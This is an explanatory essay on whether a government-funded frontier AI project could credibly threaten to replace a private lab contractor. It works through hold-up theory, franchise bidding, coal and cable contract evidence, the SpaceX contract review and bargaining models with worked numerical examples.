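# Can a public AI project credibly threaten to replace its contractor? Hold-up and incumbent advantage when a private lab owns the key assets

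## Why would a public AI project want the power to dismiss its contractor?

A public AI project is a programme in which one or more governments pay for the development of frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Governments have little of what this work needs. A few private companies, called labs, employ most of the researchers and control most of the advanced chips and trained models. Some proposals would therefore have the project hire a lab as its contractor. The hardest questions arise when the lab does the work with its own staff and computers and also holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The project supplies the money, sets the terms and keeps the right to dismiss the lab and hire another.

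A right to dismiss the lab takes a few lines to write into a contract. Its value depends on what the project could do afterwards, and on what the lab believes the project could do.

### The arrangement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western technology companies. The members would pool money for a very large computing cluster and train a frontier model on it as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would buy the next generation of chips and train again every year or two. They would pool money because of the cost. Belfield estimates that a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. They would include private partners because the state lacks the staff and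 experience. Buying the labs outright would cost trillions at market prices, and seizing them would start a long legal fight.

Belfield compares the AI partnership to the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme that produced the F-35 aircraft, in which Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor and works with subcontractors from the participating countries. In the AI version, the US government would probably make the decisions after consulting allies and companies, and any of them could withdraw. Belfield does not discuss whether the partnership could dismiss its lead contractor, and the fighter programme is a discouraging model on that point. EurAsian Times reported in June 2026 that Lockheed Martin keeps rights over much of the aircraft's software and technical data, and that the government has therefore depended on the company for upgrades and maintenance data.

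A second proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), sketches a treaty organisation that would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Choosing the lab would require two-thirds of the votes, which would be weighted by investment, and the United States would hold 52 per cent. If the same rule applied to replacing the lab, the United States could block a dismissal but would need other members' votes to carry one out.

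The two proposals also divide the assets differently from the arrangement above. Belfield's partnership would buy the chips and build the cluster itself. Forethought's organisation would own the resulting models and the other intellectual property. In both, the lab would still provide the staff and the methods. A project in a hurry might have to let the lab keep the computers and the weights as well.

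Governments have hired private managers for joint ventures before. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a private company called COMSAT managed Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the global satellite communications network, for its first 15 years. The US government had established COMSAT. A current example is the combat aircraft that Britain, Japan and Italy are developing together. Janes reported that the agency acting for the three governments gave the prime contractor, Edgewing, a £686 million bridging contract in April 2026 and then a fuller one lasting 18 months. Short contracts like these come up for renewal often, but they do not create another contractor that could take over the work.

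### Why a contract is not enough

A project can't settle everything in advance, even with a good contract. Oliver Hart (2017) explained why in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, using the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine, with no other plant or mine nearby. The two owners sign a long contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list beforehand every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, ash becomes a problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't forbid it.

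Economists call such a contract incomplete because it cannot specify in advance, in enforceable terms, what each side must do in every circumstance. Someone has to decide the matters it leaves open, and in Hart's theory, owning an asset means having the right to decide them. The mine's owner may therefore deliver the ashy coal or ask a high price to stop.

The plant's owner could ignore the demand if another mine were close. A party's outside option is what it would get by leaving a relationship, and the plant's is coal hauled over a long distance. *Economic governance*, the Nobel Prize's introduction to the work of the economist Oliver Williamson, explains that without its neighbour, the plant's value depends on the distance to the second-nearest mine, and the mine's value on the distance to the second-nearest plant. Both are specific assets, which means they are worth much more in this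 trading relationship than in their next best use.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, put numbers on what is at stake. Their example was a printing press, but the same figures serve for the mine:

- The plant pays the mine $5,500 a day. Running the mine costs $1,500 and paying off the investment in it costs $4,000, so its owner just breaks even.
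- Moved elsewhere, the mine's equipment would earn $1,000 a day. The quasi-rent is the part of the return that the move would destroy: $5,500 less $1,500 less $1,000, or $3,000 a day.
- A second, more distant plant would pay at most $3,500 a day for the coal. The first plant can therefore cut its price almost to $3,500 and take nearly $2,000 of the quasi-rent.

After the cut, the mine's owner no longer recovers the investment but still does better by staying than by leaving. Without a second buyer, the whole $3,000 would be at risk.

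This is called hold-up. One side waits until the other has committed itself, then uses that dependence to get better terms. In Hart's example the mine's owner does this to the plant, and in the calculation above the plant's owner does it to the mine. A clearly written contract does not always prevent it. Klein and his co-authors point out that the owner of a press can threaten to remove it in plain breach of contract, because even a short stoppage while the lawyers argue costs a newspaper a great deal.

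Electric utilities have dealt with dependence on coal suppliers by binding them to long contracts or buying them. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, examined 277 contracts between coal suppliers and utilities and found that the parties made longer commitments when relationship-specific investments mattered more. The Nobel introduction cites a study in which a plant beside a mine was about six times more likely than other coal-burning plants to be fully integrated with its supplier. Because these buyers did not rely on a right to walk away, a public project should be cautious about relying on one.

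The theory has critics, and Hart is partly one of them. According to VoxEU, he has left it aside in nearly all his recent work because of an objection from the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. They argued, roughly, that parties who can foresee their possible gains and losses can write clever contracts that work even when the parties cannot describe the events themselves. The objection is serious for coal but weaker for frontier AI, because a government and a lab would struggle to foresee even the gains and losses from a model that nobody has trained.

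### What dismissal is for

The public AI project is in the same position as the plant's owner. The equivalent of the ash might be how much testing the lab does before it releases a model, how many employees have access to the weights, or whether to halt a training run that produces an unexpected ability. The power to dismiss the lab gives the project something to bargain with when such questions come up, and it has three uses.

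The most familiar reason is to hold down the price. At renewal, or whenever the project wants work that the contract does not cover, a lab that knows it won't be replaced can ask for far more than the work costs. If another lab is available, the project need not pay more than switching would cost. Klein and his co-authors describe two ways to enforce a long-term bargain, a guarantee that courts uphold and the prospect of losing future business. Because legal redress is slow and expensive, they expect firms to rely on the second as well.

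The power to dismiss a contractor can also discipline its conduct on safety and security, where a price cut would be no remedy. In the slides for *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2016) replaces the mine with a private prison. The company running it can save money in ways the contract allows, for instance by hiring cheaper, less trained guards, and the public bears the loss of quality. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had concluded in 1997 that this danger probably outweighs the benefits of private management in maximum-security prisons, where the quality of the guards matters most.

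A frontier lab could make similar savings on security. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Stopping a hostile state takes the fourth or fifth level. Getting there could mean intrusive vetting, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices, which would make hiring harder and slow research. Belfield therefore expects no company to do it voluntarily unless government requires and helps its competitors to do the same. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that firms should not bear disproportionate costs for measures that mainly protect national security rather than their own commercial interests.

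Paying the lab for the extra security closes part of that gap, but it does not help much with precautions that officials cannot easily observe, or with lapses that they suspect but could not prove in court. A right to dismiss the lab without proving a breach covers those cases, at least on paper. The right also matters because damages paid after a theft would not bring back the stolen weights.

The remaining use of this power is to replace an operator that fails. A lab might fall behind its rivals, run out of money or lose the people who made it worth hiring. Venture capitalists plan for this. In the contracts that Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied, in work that Hart cites, control could pass to the investor if earnings or net worth fell below a stated level. A project could write similar triggers, though it is harder to measure whether a lab has fallen behind than to measure its earnings.

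The threat of dismissal can serve the other two purposes, keeping prices down and security up, without ever being carried out. When the operator has failed, the project must actually replace it, and a successor has to be able to start. But the project gives up less by dismissing a failed lab than by dismissing a good one.

The power to dismiss a contractor can also weaken the contractor's incentive to innovate. Hart observes that a mine manager has less reason to come up with better ways of mining if the plant's owner can fire the manager and use the idea anyway. A lab in that position might keep its best methods for its commercial products, or charge more at the outset for the risk.

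### Two views of whether the power is real

In Hart's lecture, a plant owner who buys the mine can order its manager to dig cleaner coal because managers are usually somewhat replaceable. The rest of the argument depends on this condition, since an indispensable manager would keep the power of hold-up even as an employee and could demand a huge pay rise for obeying.

If frontier labs are like the indispensable manager, the right to terminate is of no use, because nobody can dismiss the only organisation able to do the work. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, makes this case in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay from early 2026. jhallard argues that there is no recipe for a frontier model. Training runs succeed or disappoint for reasons the staff cannot at first explain, and the knowledge of a handful of researchers separates the leading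 labs from the middle of the field. Money does not reliably buy a substitute. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but when jhallard wrote, it had not regained a place beside the leading American labs.

A lead also reinforces itself. Good models attract users, whose behaviour supplies training data, and revenue, which helps to raise money for more computers. Good coding models help developers write the software that produces the next model faster. On this view, a project that dismissed its lab would lose the lead it was paying for, and its new contractor would start behind a competitor whose progress was still accelerating. The essay is about nationalisation, and its account of a lab's decline under government pressure is an invented scenario, but the features it relies on would matter just as much to a project trying to change contractors.

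The opposite view is that rival labs are now so close in capability that dismissing a contractor is an ordinary business decision. Epoch AI, a research group, combines test results into one index of model capability. The Decoder reported that the top place on that index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay there was about seven weeks. In the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI (2026) likewise found that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that labs increasingly compete on cost, reliability and usefulness.

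If no rival lab would take the contract, the project could fall back on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to run. Epoch AI estimates that these models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A project that changed labs might therefore lose only weeks of progress, and one that found no willing lab might lose a few months. The project also has a reason to want the power to switch, because the lead passes from one lab to another and a project that could never switch would spend much of its time with a lab that was behind.

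The evidence for the second view concerns finished models, which a customer can compare and buy, while the evidence for the first concerns the organisations that make the next one. jhallard accepts both, observing that places on the leaderboards change within weeks or days, but among only three or four companies. That is probably enough competition for a project that only buys access to a model. But a project that has commissioned a model needs one of those companies to be free, willing and able to take over work that another lab has shaped around its own methods. The labs may be close substitutes when the project chooses a contractor but poor ones a few years later, a change that Williamson called the fundamental transformation.

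## How does an open competition end in dependence on one supplier?

In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz proposed a way to buy from a monopolist without paying a monopoly price. A town could auction the franchise, the exclusive right to supply it with water or electricity, to the firm offering the lowest price per unit. Demsetz was responding to the usual argument for price regulation, which held that one firm can supply a town more cheaply than two but will overcharge if it has no rivals. He argued that many firms can bid for a market with room for only one supplier, and that their competition would keep prices down after the award. A public AI project that invites several labs to bid and then hires one of them relies on the same reasoning.

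Demsetz's example was a state that makes car owners buy licence plates every year, where one manufacturer can make all the plates more cheaply than several could. If enough qualified firms compete for the annual contract without colluding, the winner's price will be close to its costs. Williamson (1985) explains in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* that the type of auction matters, because if the state sold the contract for the largest lump sum, firms would pay in advance for the right to charge drivers the monopoly price. The idea was already a century old when Demsetz used it. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, quote Sir Edwin Chadwick, who in 1859 recommended "competition for the field" in railways, gas, water, taxis and burials.

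Demsetz set aside durable equipment and uncertainty as "irrelevant complications". He thought both had practical answers anyway, since a new supplier could take over the old one's trunk lines and private firms manage long contracts without a regulator. In 1972 the legal scholar Richard Posner applied the argument to policy, urging cities to auction cable television franchises to the firm promising the lowest rates. He preferred short franchises because the two sides would not have to foresee everything, and an operator that expected to bid again soon would have a reason to perform well.

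Two economists, Oliver Williamson and Victor Goldberg, replied separately in 1976 that the supposedly irrelevant complications are decisive. In *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, Williamson (1976) wanted to separate the services for which some regulation is hard to avoid from those that markets can handle, not to defend regulation in general. A firm will not lay cables across a city for a one-year contract, so the contract has to be long. Nobody can foresee the costs and technology of the next 15 years, so the contract also needs audits, a procedure for disputes, and rules for adjusting prices, which leave the city doing much of what a regulator does.

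### The fundamental transformation

They also argued that the competition does not repeat itself. This matters more than the other part of their reply to a project that hopes to discipline its contractor by holding the competition again.

In the first competition, the buyer can choose among several qualified firms, none with a large advantage. The winner then buys equipment, chooses sites and trains staff to suit this buyer, while the buyer arranges its work around the winner. Both learn from doing the job, while the losing bidders neither make these investments nor gain the experience.

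Later, something happens that the contract does not cover. Both sides would gain from a new arrangement, but each wants most of the gain for itself and has few or no other partners to turn to. This is called small-numbers bargaining. Williamson expects it to make some useful changes hard to agree on and to keep others from being proposed at all, because the side that thinks of them fears losing the benefit in the haggling.

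When the contract expires, the firms that lost the first round may still be in business and want the work, but they now have to bid against a firm that has already built and learned what they would need to. The buyer would also lose something valuable by switching to one of them. Williamson called this change from many bidders to two mutually dependent parties the fundamental transformation, and it can happen even when the original competition was honest.

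A supplier's long tenure does not prove that competition has given way to dependence. Williamson notes that without specialised investments, a supplier may keep a contract for years simply because it keeps matching its rivals' bids. A buyer of licence plates might use the same manufacturer for a decade and still be able to switch at any time.

The transformation also depends on human limitations. If people could write a contract that covered every event, the buyer would have nothing to renegotiate, and if they could trust one another completely, a general promise to share information and cooperate would fill any gaps. Williamson assumes only that some people take advantage of others some of the time, and that it is hard to tell in advance who they are. In *Transaction cost economics*, an overview for students, he adds that cooperation tends to survive routine disturbances but to come under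 strain as the stakes rise. A lab could therefore be a cooperative contractor for years without giving the project much evidence of how it would behave in a dispute worth billions of dollars.

Courts cannot reliably settle what a contract leaves open. Masten (2021), in *Adaptation, adjudication, and private ordering*, argues that judges seldom have the detailed knowledge or expertise to determine what the parties should have done after an unforeseen event. On this view, contract terms are often a starting point for bargaining, and a termination clause gives the project little leverage unless it has a workable alternative to the contractor.

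Much of what makes the buyer dependent is also useful to it. People who have worked together for years need fewer explanations, and they notice when a colleague in the other organisation is worried. Williamson thinks that individuals who value their integrity may refuse to help their own organisation exploit a loophole, and that relationships with this kind of trust survive more stress. A project that dismissed its contractor would lose this familiarity and trust as well as the equipment, and would need time to rebuild them with a new contractor.

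### Which investments create dependence

Everything in this argument depends on specific assets. Crocker and Masten distinguish four forms:

- **Physical assets** are machines or tools made for a particular customer. Some power plants, for example, have boilers designed for coal with particular properties.
- **Site-specific assets** stand next to the other party's plant to save on transport, like a power station at the mouth of a mine.
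- **Human assets** are skills and knowledge that are valuable only in dealing with one partner.
- **Dedicated assets** are ordinary capacity that a firm adds to serve one large customer. A mine that expands for a single utility produces the same coal as before, but it may have nowhere to sell the extra output if the utility leaves.

*Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), adds brand names and assets whose value depends on timing. Timing matters for petroleum coke, a bulky by-product of oil refining that is a fire hazard and expensive to store. If the buyer does not collect it promptly, the refinery may have to slow down or even stop, which costs far more than the coke is worth. Crocker and Masten describe a 1987 study in which contracts therefore tended to require immediate removal, with large penalties for failure. A public project that believes it is in a race is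 similarly vulnerable, because its contractor could gain leverage from a delay of a few months even if another lab could eventually do the work just as well.

The buyer can foresee some of these investments. If a project pays for a power station beside a computing cluster, everyone knows when the contract is awarded that the station will be hard to move. Human assets are harder to plan for because they accumulate during the work. Williamson also points out that the degree of specificity is partly a design choice. A buyer can ask for a more standard product to make changing suppliers easier, but that product will usually perform less well. This could be an unpleasant trade for a frontier project, since it hires a leading lab for performance.

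### Why the incumbent starts ahead at renewal

Bidding parity exists when a challenger can compete on equal terms with the incumbent, the contractor that already holds the work. Posner saw that cable franchising threatened this parity because a network outlasts a short franchise, so a challenger that had to build its own would lose to an incumbent that already had one. He proposed that the franchise require the incumbent to sell its plant to the successor, if the successor wanted it, at the original cost less depreciation.

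Williamson replied that the original cost is whatever the incumbent recorded. An incumbent that owns its equipment supplier, or takes kickbacks from one, can inflate the purchase prices. It can also record maintenance wages as the cost of installing new plant. The parties can dispute depreciation too, especially when technology changes fast enough to make working equipment obsolete. A city can send in auditors, but that again brings the arrangement closer to regulation. The challenger would have to show that the figures were too high, and it knows less about them than anyone else in the dispute.

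Even an honest figure for depreciated cost would not settle the price. Posner let the successor choose whether to buy, so the figure is only a ceiling. The successor could offer what the equipment would fetch in its next best use, which for specialised equipment is usually a small fraction of the depreciated cost. The two firms would have a wide range to haggle over and no competition to push them towards a particular price.

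Los Angeles tried to address the problem in an ordinance that Williamson reproduces. When a franchise expired, the city could buy the utility's property at a fair value, defined as actual cost less depreciation, with allowance for obsolescence but none for goodwill or earning power. The city and the company would each appoint an arbitrator, and those two would choose a third. If either side failed to appoint one, a judge would do so. The arbitrators had three months to decide. Rules like these make a transfer more practical, but the city still has to want the property, pay for it and find someone to run it.

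The difficulty largely disappears if the equipment is general-purpose or wears out before the contract ends. A firm that loses the contract can use general-purpose machines, such as those that might cut and stamp licence plates, for other work, and the winner can easily get equivalent ones. If the equipment has worn out, there is nothing to transfer. Most utilities meet neither condition, because their networks are specialised and last for decades.

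Posner and Demsetz did not discuss staff, which Williamson considered a serious omission. Experienced workers know the quirks of supposedly identical machines. They have found better ways of running a particular process, adapted to one another as a team, and developed their own channels and shorthand for sharing information. The incumbent would gain no advantage from this if all of them would work for a challenger on the same terms, but some may resist the move. A challenger that recruits only a few of them gets what they know as individuals but only part of what the team could do.

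The incumbent also benefits from what the buyer knows about it. Over years of dealing with a supplier, a buyer learns how far to trust it, and Williamson observes that people cannot fully pass such knowledge on to others. The buyer has no comparable knowledge of the challengers, so even an official with no loyalty to the incumbent may reasonably prefer a contractor whose faults are known.

Officials also have reasons to avoid replacing a contractor. Williamson expects an agency to prefer a compromise with a contractor that performs badly, since dismissing it could look like an admission that the agency chose the wrong firm. The contractor may also sue. If the agency dismissed contractors for small failures, bidders would stop believing in long contracts and would invest less. Incumbents can also lobby. In the early 1980s the US Senate passed a bill to give existing cable operators a "substantial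 preference" at renewal, in return for leasing out up to 15 per cent of their channels.

Firms that expect the first contract to bring an advantage in every later one should offer a lower price to win it, which would compensate the buyer in advance. Williamson accepts that bids will reflect advantages the bidders anticipate, but he considers this strategy risky for the bidder and the resulting prices a poor guide to costs. An initial discount is even less adequate when the buyer wants leverage over conduct, because it does little to help a public project influence a lab's security practices in the fifth year.

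### Oakland's cable franchise

Williamson tested his argument on Oakland, California, which invited bids in 1970 to install and run a cable television system. According to Crocker and Masten, the city promised the franchise to the bidder with the lowest monthly fee for basic service. It left the price of the second tier of channels and annual changes to the basic fee to be agreed later. The contract ran for 15 years. It provided for damages, and the city could terminate it if the operator missed its deadlines.

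The city therefore had the kind of protection that a public AI project might write into its own contract, but it still ran into trouble at each stage. The simple award rule encouraged misleading and possibly deceptive bidding, since a firm could promise cheap basic service without committing to prices for other services. The city and the operator then quarrelled over prices, quality and the pace of construction. Oakland had the right to acquire the system and transfer it to another operator, but it was unable or unwilling to do so. It therefore had to choose between regulating the operator and putting up with its monopoly power.

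Politics played a part too. Williamson argues that frequent renegotiation favors firms that are good at dealing with officials over firms that are merely good at the work, and gives the two kinds of firm a reason to merge, as two firms did in Oakland.

Williamson recognised that one city cannot settle a general question. Later studies of cable franchises found milder problems on average, although incumbents almost always kept their contracts. London Underground's 30-year contract for running and renewing its electricity network is a more direct counter-example. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* concludes that the tender was feasible and advantageous, and that Oakland's difficulties did not arise. But London Underground had only recently held the competition, so its experience is good evidence that a buyer can run a sound first auction for a complex service,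 but does not show what happens when a challenger faces a contractor that has had 30 years to learn the network.

American cities had tried something close to Demsetz's scheme long before he proposed it. Crocker and Masten summarise research by George Priest, who found that through most of the nineteenth century cities bought gas, water, sewerage, street railways and later electricity through franchise contracts. These usually lasted 20 to 30 years and sometimes 50. Cities had trouble specifying the service, adapting the terms and checking performance. They first wrote more detailed contracts. When that failed, they moved to general terms and left council committees or boards of arbitrators to settle prices and details. By the time states set up regulatory commissions in the early 1900s, many cities were already regulating their suppliers through these franchise arrangements.

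Masten explains that private water companies also seldom charged by the gallon and relied on fixed fees and payments from the city. A company that earned nothing from supplying more water had little reason to extend or improve its system unless the city agreed to pay, so every improvement could start a new negotiation. He suggests that this helped lead cities to take over their waterworks. An AI contract with a fixed fee would have the same weakness whenever the project wanted extra testing or tighter security.

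### What coal contracts show

The theory predicts that buyers and sellers who expect to become dependent on each other will not rely on frequent rebidding. Consistent with this, Joskow found that coal suppliers and utilities signed longer contracts when their investments were more specific to their relationship. Crocker and Masten give the details.

The contracts were in force in 1979, and Joskow compared them by region. In the East, many small mines produce fairly uniform coal, distances are short, and utilities have several ways to transport it, so a plant can change suppliers without much difficulty. Western mines are very large and far apart, and the quality of their coal varies more, so a western plant is more likely to have a boiler and a location that suit one mine. Other things equal, western contracts ran 11 years longer on average than eastern ones, and contracts with plants at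 the mouth of a mine ran a further 12 years. Joskow used the quantity of coal as a measure of dedicated capacity and found that each additional million tons added about 13 years.

These effects are large and follow the pattern the theory predicts, but they are evidence about precautions. Joskow observed utilities and mines acting as though repeated bargaining would be dangerous, which is different from observing one exploit the other.

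Coal prices in the following years come closer to a direct test. In a related study of 158 contracts, Joskow found that 78 per cent adjusted a base price by a formula tied to production costs, such as wages and explosives. When demand for coal fell in the early 1980s, market prices dropped but contract prices did not, which gave utilities a strong motive to walk away or force new terms. Some contracts changed, but Crocker and Masten report that most survived, perhaps because the parties feared legal action. A long contract with clear terms can therefore hold up under considerable pressure, at least when the product is coal and a court can tell whether the buyer has paid.

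Uncertainty, by contrast, favours shorter contracts, because a long commitment is riskier when conditions may change. In their own work on natural-gas contracts, Crocker and Masten estimated that the turmoil after the 1973 oil embargo shortened agreements by about three years. Frontier AI development combines great uncertainty with highly specialised investment, which is a reason to sign a long contract. When both are present, Crocker and Masten expect private firms to bring the work in-house and governments to regulate it. This is discouraging for a project that would rely on periodic competition instead.

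The wider evidence is similar. Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests of transaction-cost economics by 2006 and called the results broadly supportive. He was not a neutral judge of his own theory, but he relied on surveys by other researchers. The theory has done well at predicting when firms will seek protection from dependence, but that success is weaker evidence of how often unprotected buyers are harmed.

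### The dispute over Fisher Body

The most famous story of hold-up, from a 1978 article by Klein, Crawford and Alchian, is now less well supported. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at Fisher's costs plus a margin. Demand for closed cars then grew much faster than either side had expected. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that Fisher took advantage of the contract, in part by refusing to build plants next to General Motors' own, and that General Motors bought the company outright in 1926 to end the problem.

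Ronald Coase, whose work on the firm had inspired Williamson's, reviewed the historical record and concluded in 2000 that no hold-up had taken place. General Motors had owned 60 per cent of Fisher since 1919, and Fisher had put its new plants close to General Motors' own. Coase believed that a firm's need for future business usually stops it from exploiting a partner. The sociologist Robert Freeland, also in 2000, argued that General Motors bought the rest of Fisher largely to keep the brothers who ran it. Benjamin Klein replied that hold-up had occurred once demand outgrew what the contract was meant to handle.

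The basic facts of this case are too disputed for it to prove that dependent buyers get exploited. The coal results and the account of how many bidders become one do not rely on it. Coase's objection is about whether a supplier with power over a buyer will use it. A lab that hopes for decades of government work might well decide not to.

Freeland's reading is more troubling for a public project. In his account, General Motors owned every factory after the purchase but became more vulnerable, because it now had to bargain with a few brothers who knew how to run the factories and whom it could not easily replace.

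## When is a threat to terminate credible, and how much can a contractor extract before it is?

A threat is credible if the party making it would have reason to carry it out when defied. The project's threat to dismiss the lab therefore becomes credible only when the lab charges so much that the project would do better to accept the trouble of changing contractors than to pay. That price is the most the lab can safely ask, even if it is willing to exploit its position.

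### The condition

The project's choice depends only on what is still to come, because the money it has already spent is gone whether it stays or leaves. If it stays, it gets the value of the incumbent's future work less the incumbent's price. If it leaves, it gets the value of a rival's work less the rival's price, but it also bears a switching cost and a delay cost. The switching cost is the one-off cost of moving the work, for instance adapting software, vetting new staff and paying two teams during the handover. The delay cost is what the project loses because results arrive later. Termination pays only if:

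rival's value − rival's price − switching cost − delay cost > incumbent's value − incumbent's price

In this invented example, one unit might be $100 million. The incumbent lab spends 60 to deliver work that the project values at 200. A rival would charge 65 for work worth 190 to the project. Switching to the rival would cost 20, and the delay would cost another 25.

Before the award, the project could hire the rival without switching or delay costs, which would leave it with 190 − 65 = 125. The future incumbent can therefore charge at most 75, since 200 − 75 is also 125. After the award, switching to the rival would leave the project with only 190 − 65 − 20 − 25 = 80, so the incumbent can charge up to 120, since 200 − 120 is also 80. The maximum price has risen by 45, the sum of the switching and delay costs, although neither lab has become better or worse at the work.

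The rival may ask for more than 65 if it knows the project has fallen out with its lab, and each unit it adds raises the incumbent's ceiling by one. The value of 190 is only an estimate, and cautious officials will raise the ceiling further by marking that value down because they have never worked with the rival.

A threat to dismiss the lab weakens as the contract runs down, unless the project is also choosing a contractor for the next term. In the example, every figure covers all the remaining work. Suppose instead that the values and prices were annual, while switching and delay still cost 20 and 25 once. With five years left, the project could spread the 45 over those years, and the incumbent's ceiling would be 84 a year. With one year left, the ceiling would be 120.

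American officials made roughly this comparison for the rocket company SpaceX in the summer of 2025. On 5 June President Trump proposed ending the government contracts of its chief executive, Elon Musk, who replied that SpaceX would start decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft. Senator Warren's office recounted the exchange in a letter about the country's dependence on Musk. Four days later an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, asked agencies for a scorecard on each SpaceX contract. *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025) reported that the scorecards were to list the contract's value and any viable competitors. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reported the conclusion that the Department of Defense and NASA could not do without most of the contracts.

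The Wall Street Journal then reported on the review, so SpaceX could learn that the government had looked for a way to leave and had mostly failed to find one.

### Where the price settles

The lab can charge at most 120, and it might settle for less. The work costs it 60, so the two sides create 200 − 60 = 140 if they stay together. If they part, the project gets 80 from the rival, and a lab without other customers gets nothing. Staying together therefore gains them 140 − 80 = 60. If they split that gain equally, the lab earns 30 above its cost and the price is 90.

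Now suppose the lab's commercial business has grown since the award, and the lab could earn 20 by serving other customers with the same staff and computers. The gain from continuing the contract falls to 40. The lab gets the 20 it could have earned anyway plus half of the 40, so the price rises to 100.

| Situation | Price | Left for the project | Lab's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling before the award | 75 | 125 | 15 |
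| Ceiling after the award | 120 | 80 | 60 |
| Equal split, lab has no other customers | 90 | 110 | 30 |
| Equal split, lab could earn 20 elsewhere | 100 | 100 | 40 |

An equal split is only a convenient assumption. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo 2000) explains that two bargainers are likely to divide the gain equally if they are equally impatient, and that otherwise the more patient one gets more. A project that thinks it is in a race would be impatient, so it would probably get less than half. A bargainer can prepare by making itself better able to wait. Muthoo's example is Margaret Thatcher, who had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before her government took on the miners' union.

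Economists also disagree about how a party's alternatives affect the price. Muthoo describes a house whose owner would accept as little as £50,000 and whose buyer would pay up to £70,000, so they agree on £60,000. A second buyer's fixed offer of £59,000 makes no difference, because the first buyer is already paying more. A fixed offer of £65,000 raises the price to £65,000 but no higher. On this view, which Muthoo calls the outside option principle, an alternative affects the price only if the party would use it.

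The principle gives the project a worse result. With no rival, the project and the lab would split the 140 equally at a price of 130, and the project would keep 70. Switching to the rival would leave the project with 80, so the lab has to lower its price to 120, but no further. The lab could earn 20 elsewhere, but that would not affect the price, because it already makes 60 at 120.

Whether 90 or 120 is the better prediction depends on why the two sides want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes two motives for settling, impatience and the risk that negotiations break down. If talks might collapse for reasons neither side controls, such as an election or a scandal, both sides must consider their alternatives, and splitting the gain over those alternatives gives 90. If impatience is the only motive and each side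 leaves only when it chooses to, the outside option principle applies and the price is 120.

Some experimental evidence supports the higher price. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the prediction that an alternative is irrelevant unless a bargainer would take it. The prediction did well against the conventional method of splitting the difference. But theory does not predict a single price when the rival is bargaining too. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea studied a seller who can deal with either of two buyers. They found that the price could fall anywhere between half and all of what the keener buyer would pay, and that costly delay was possible. The ceiling of 120 is therefore reliable only while the rival's price stays at 65, and any prediction of a price below it is rough.

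Cheaper switching helps the project whether the rival's offer sets the price or the two sides split the gain. Taking 10 off the combined cost of switching and delay lowers the price by 10 in the first case and by 5 in the second. Buyers therefore have a reason to spend money on alternatives they hope not to use. Klein and colleagues mention a newspaper publisher that keeps standby presses that would otherwise not be worth having. A second AI contractor would serve a similar purpose, though it would also cost money.

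### Taking the 45 as weaker safety work

The lab can also exploit its advantage by cutting quality instead of raising the price. Suppose it keeps the price at 75 but cuts back on testing and security until the work is worth 45 less to the project. The project now pays 75 for work worth 155. That leaves it with 80, the same as it would get by switching, so it has no more reason to dismiss the lab than it had at a price of 120.

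This form of extraction is wasteful because the project loses more than the lab gains. If the abandoned safety work would have cost the lab 30, the lab gains 30 while the project loses 45. Raising the price by 45 instead would give the lab 15 more and leave the project no worse off. But the project has to agree to a higher price, whereas the lab can take less care over matters the contract leaves open without asking anyone. It can also give excuses that are hard to check. Klein and colleagues observe that the owner of a printing press can invent breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs, and that a customer will struggle to prove otherwise in court. A lab could similarly blame a shortage of computers for less thorough safety tests.

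The loss can also exceed 45. If officials notice only half of the decline, the lab can cut safety work worth 90 before they think dismissal is worthwhile. The same happens if part of the risk falls on people the project does not count, such as citizens of countries outside it.

Paying more does not solve the problem by itself. At the price of 90, the project is still 30 better off than it would be with the rival, so the lab could let standards fall by another 30 before the project had reason to leave. All of these figures measure the most a lab could extract without being replaced. Many people at frontier labs care about safety for its own sake, and a careful lab might extract none of it.

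### Threats that would not hurt

Even a credible threat to terminate works only if losing the contract would hurt the lab enough to change its conduct.

Suppose the project demands extra, unpaid security work that would cost the lab 25. At a price of 90, a lab with no other customers would lose a profit of 30 if the project dismissed it, so it should do the work. At a price of 100, a lab that could earn 20 elsewhere would lose a profit of 40 but recover half of it. Its net loss of 20 is less than the cost of the work, so it should refuse even if it is certain to be dismissed. The project therefore has less influence over the second lab, despite paying it more.

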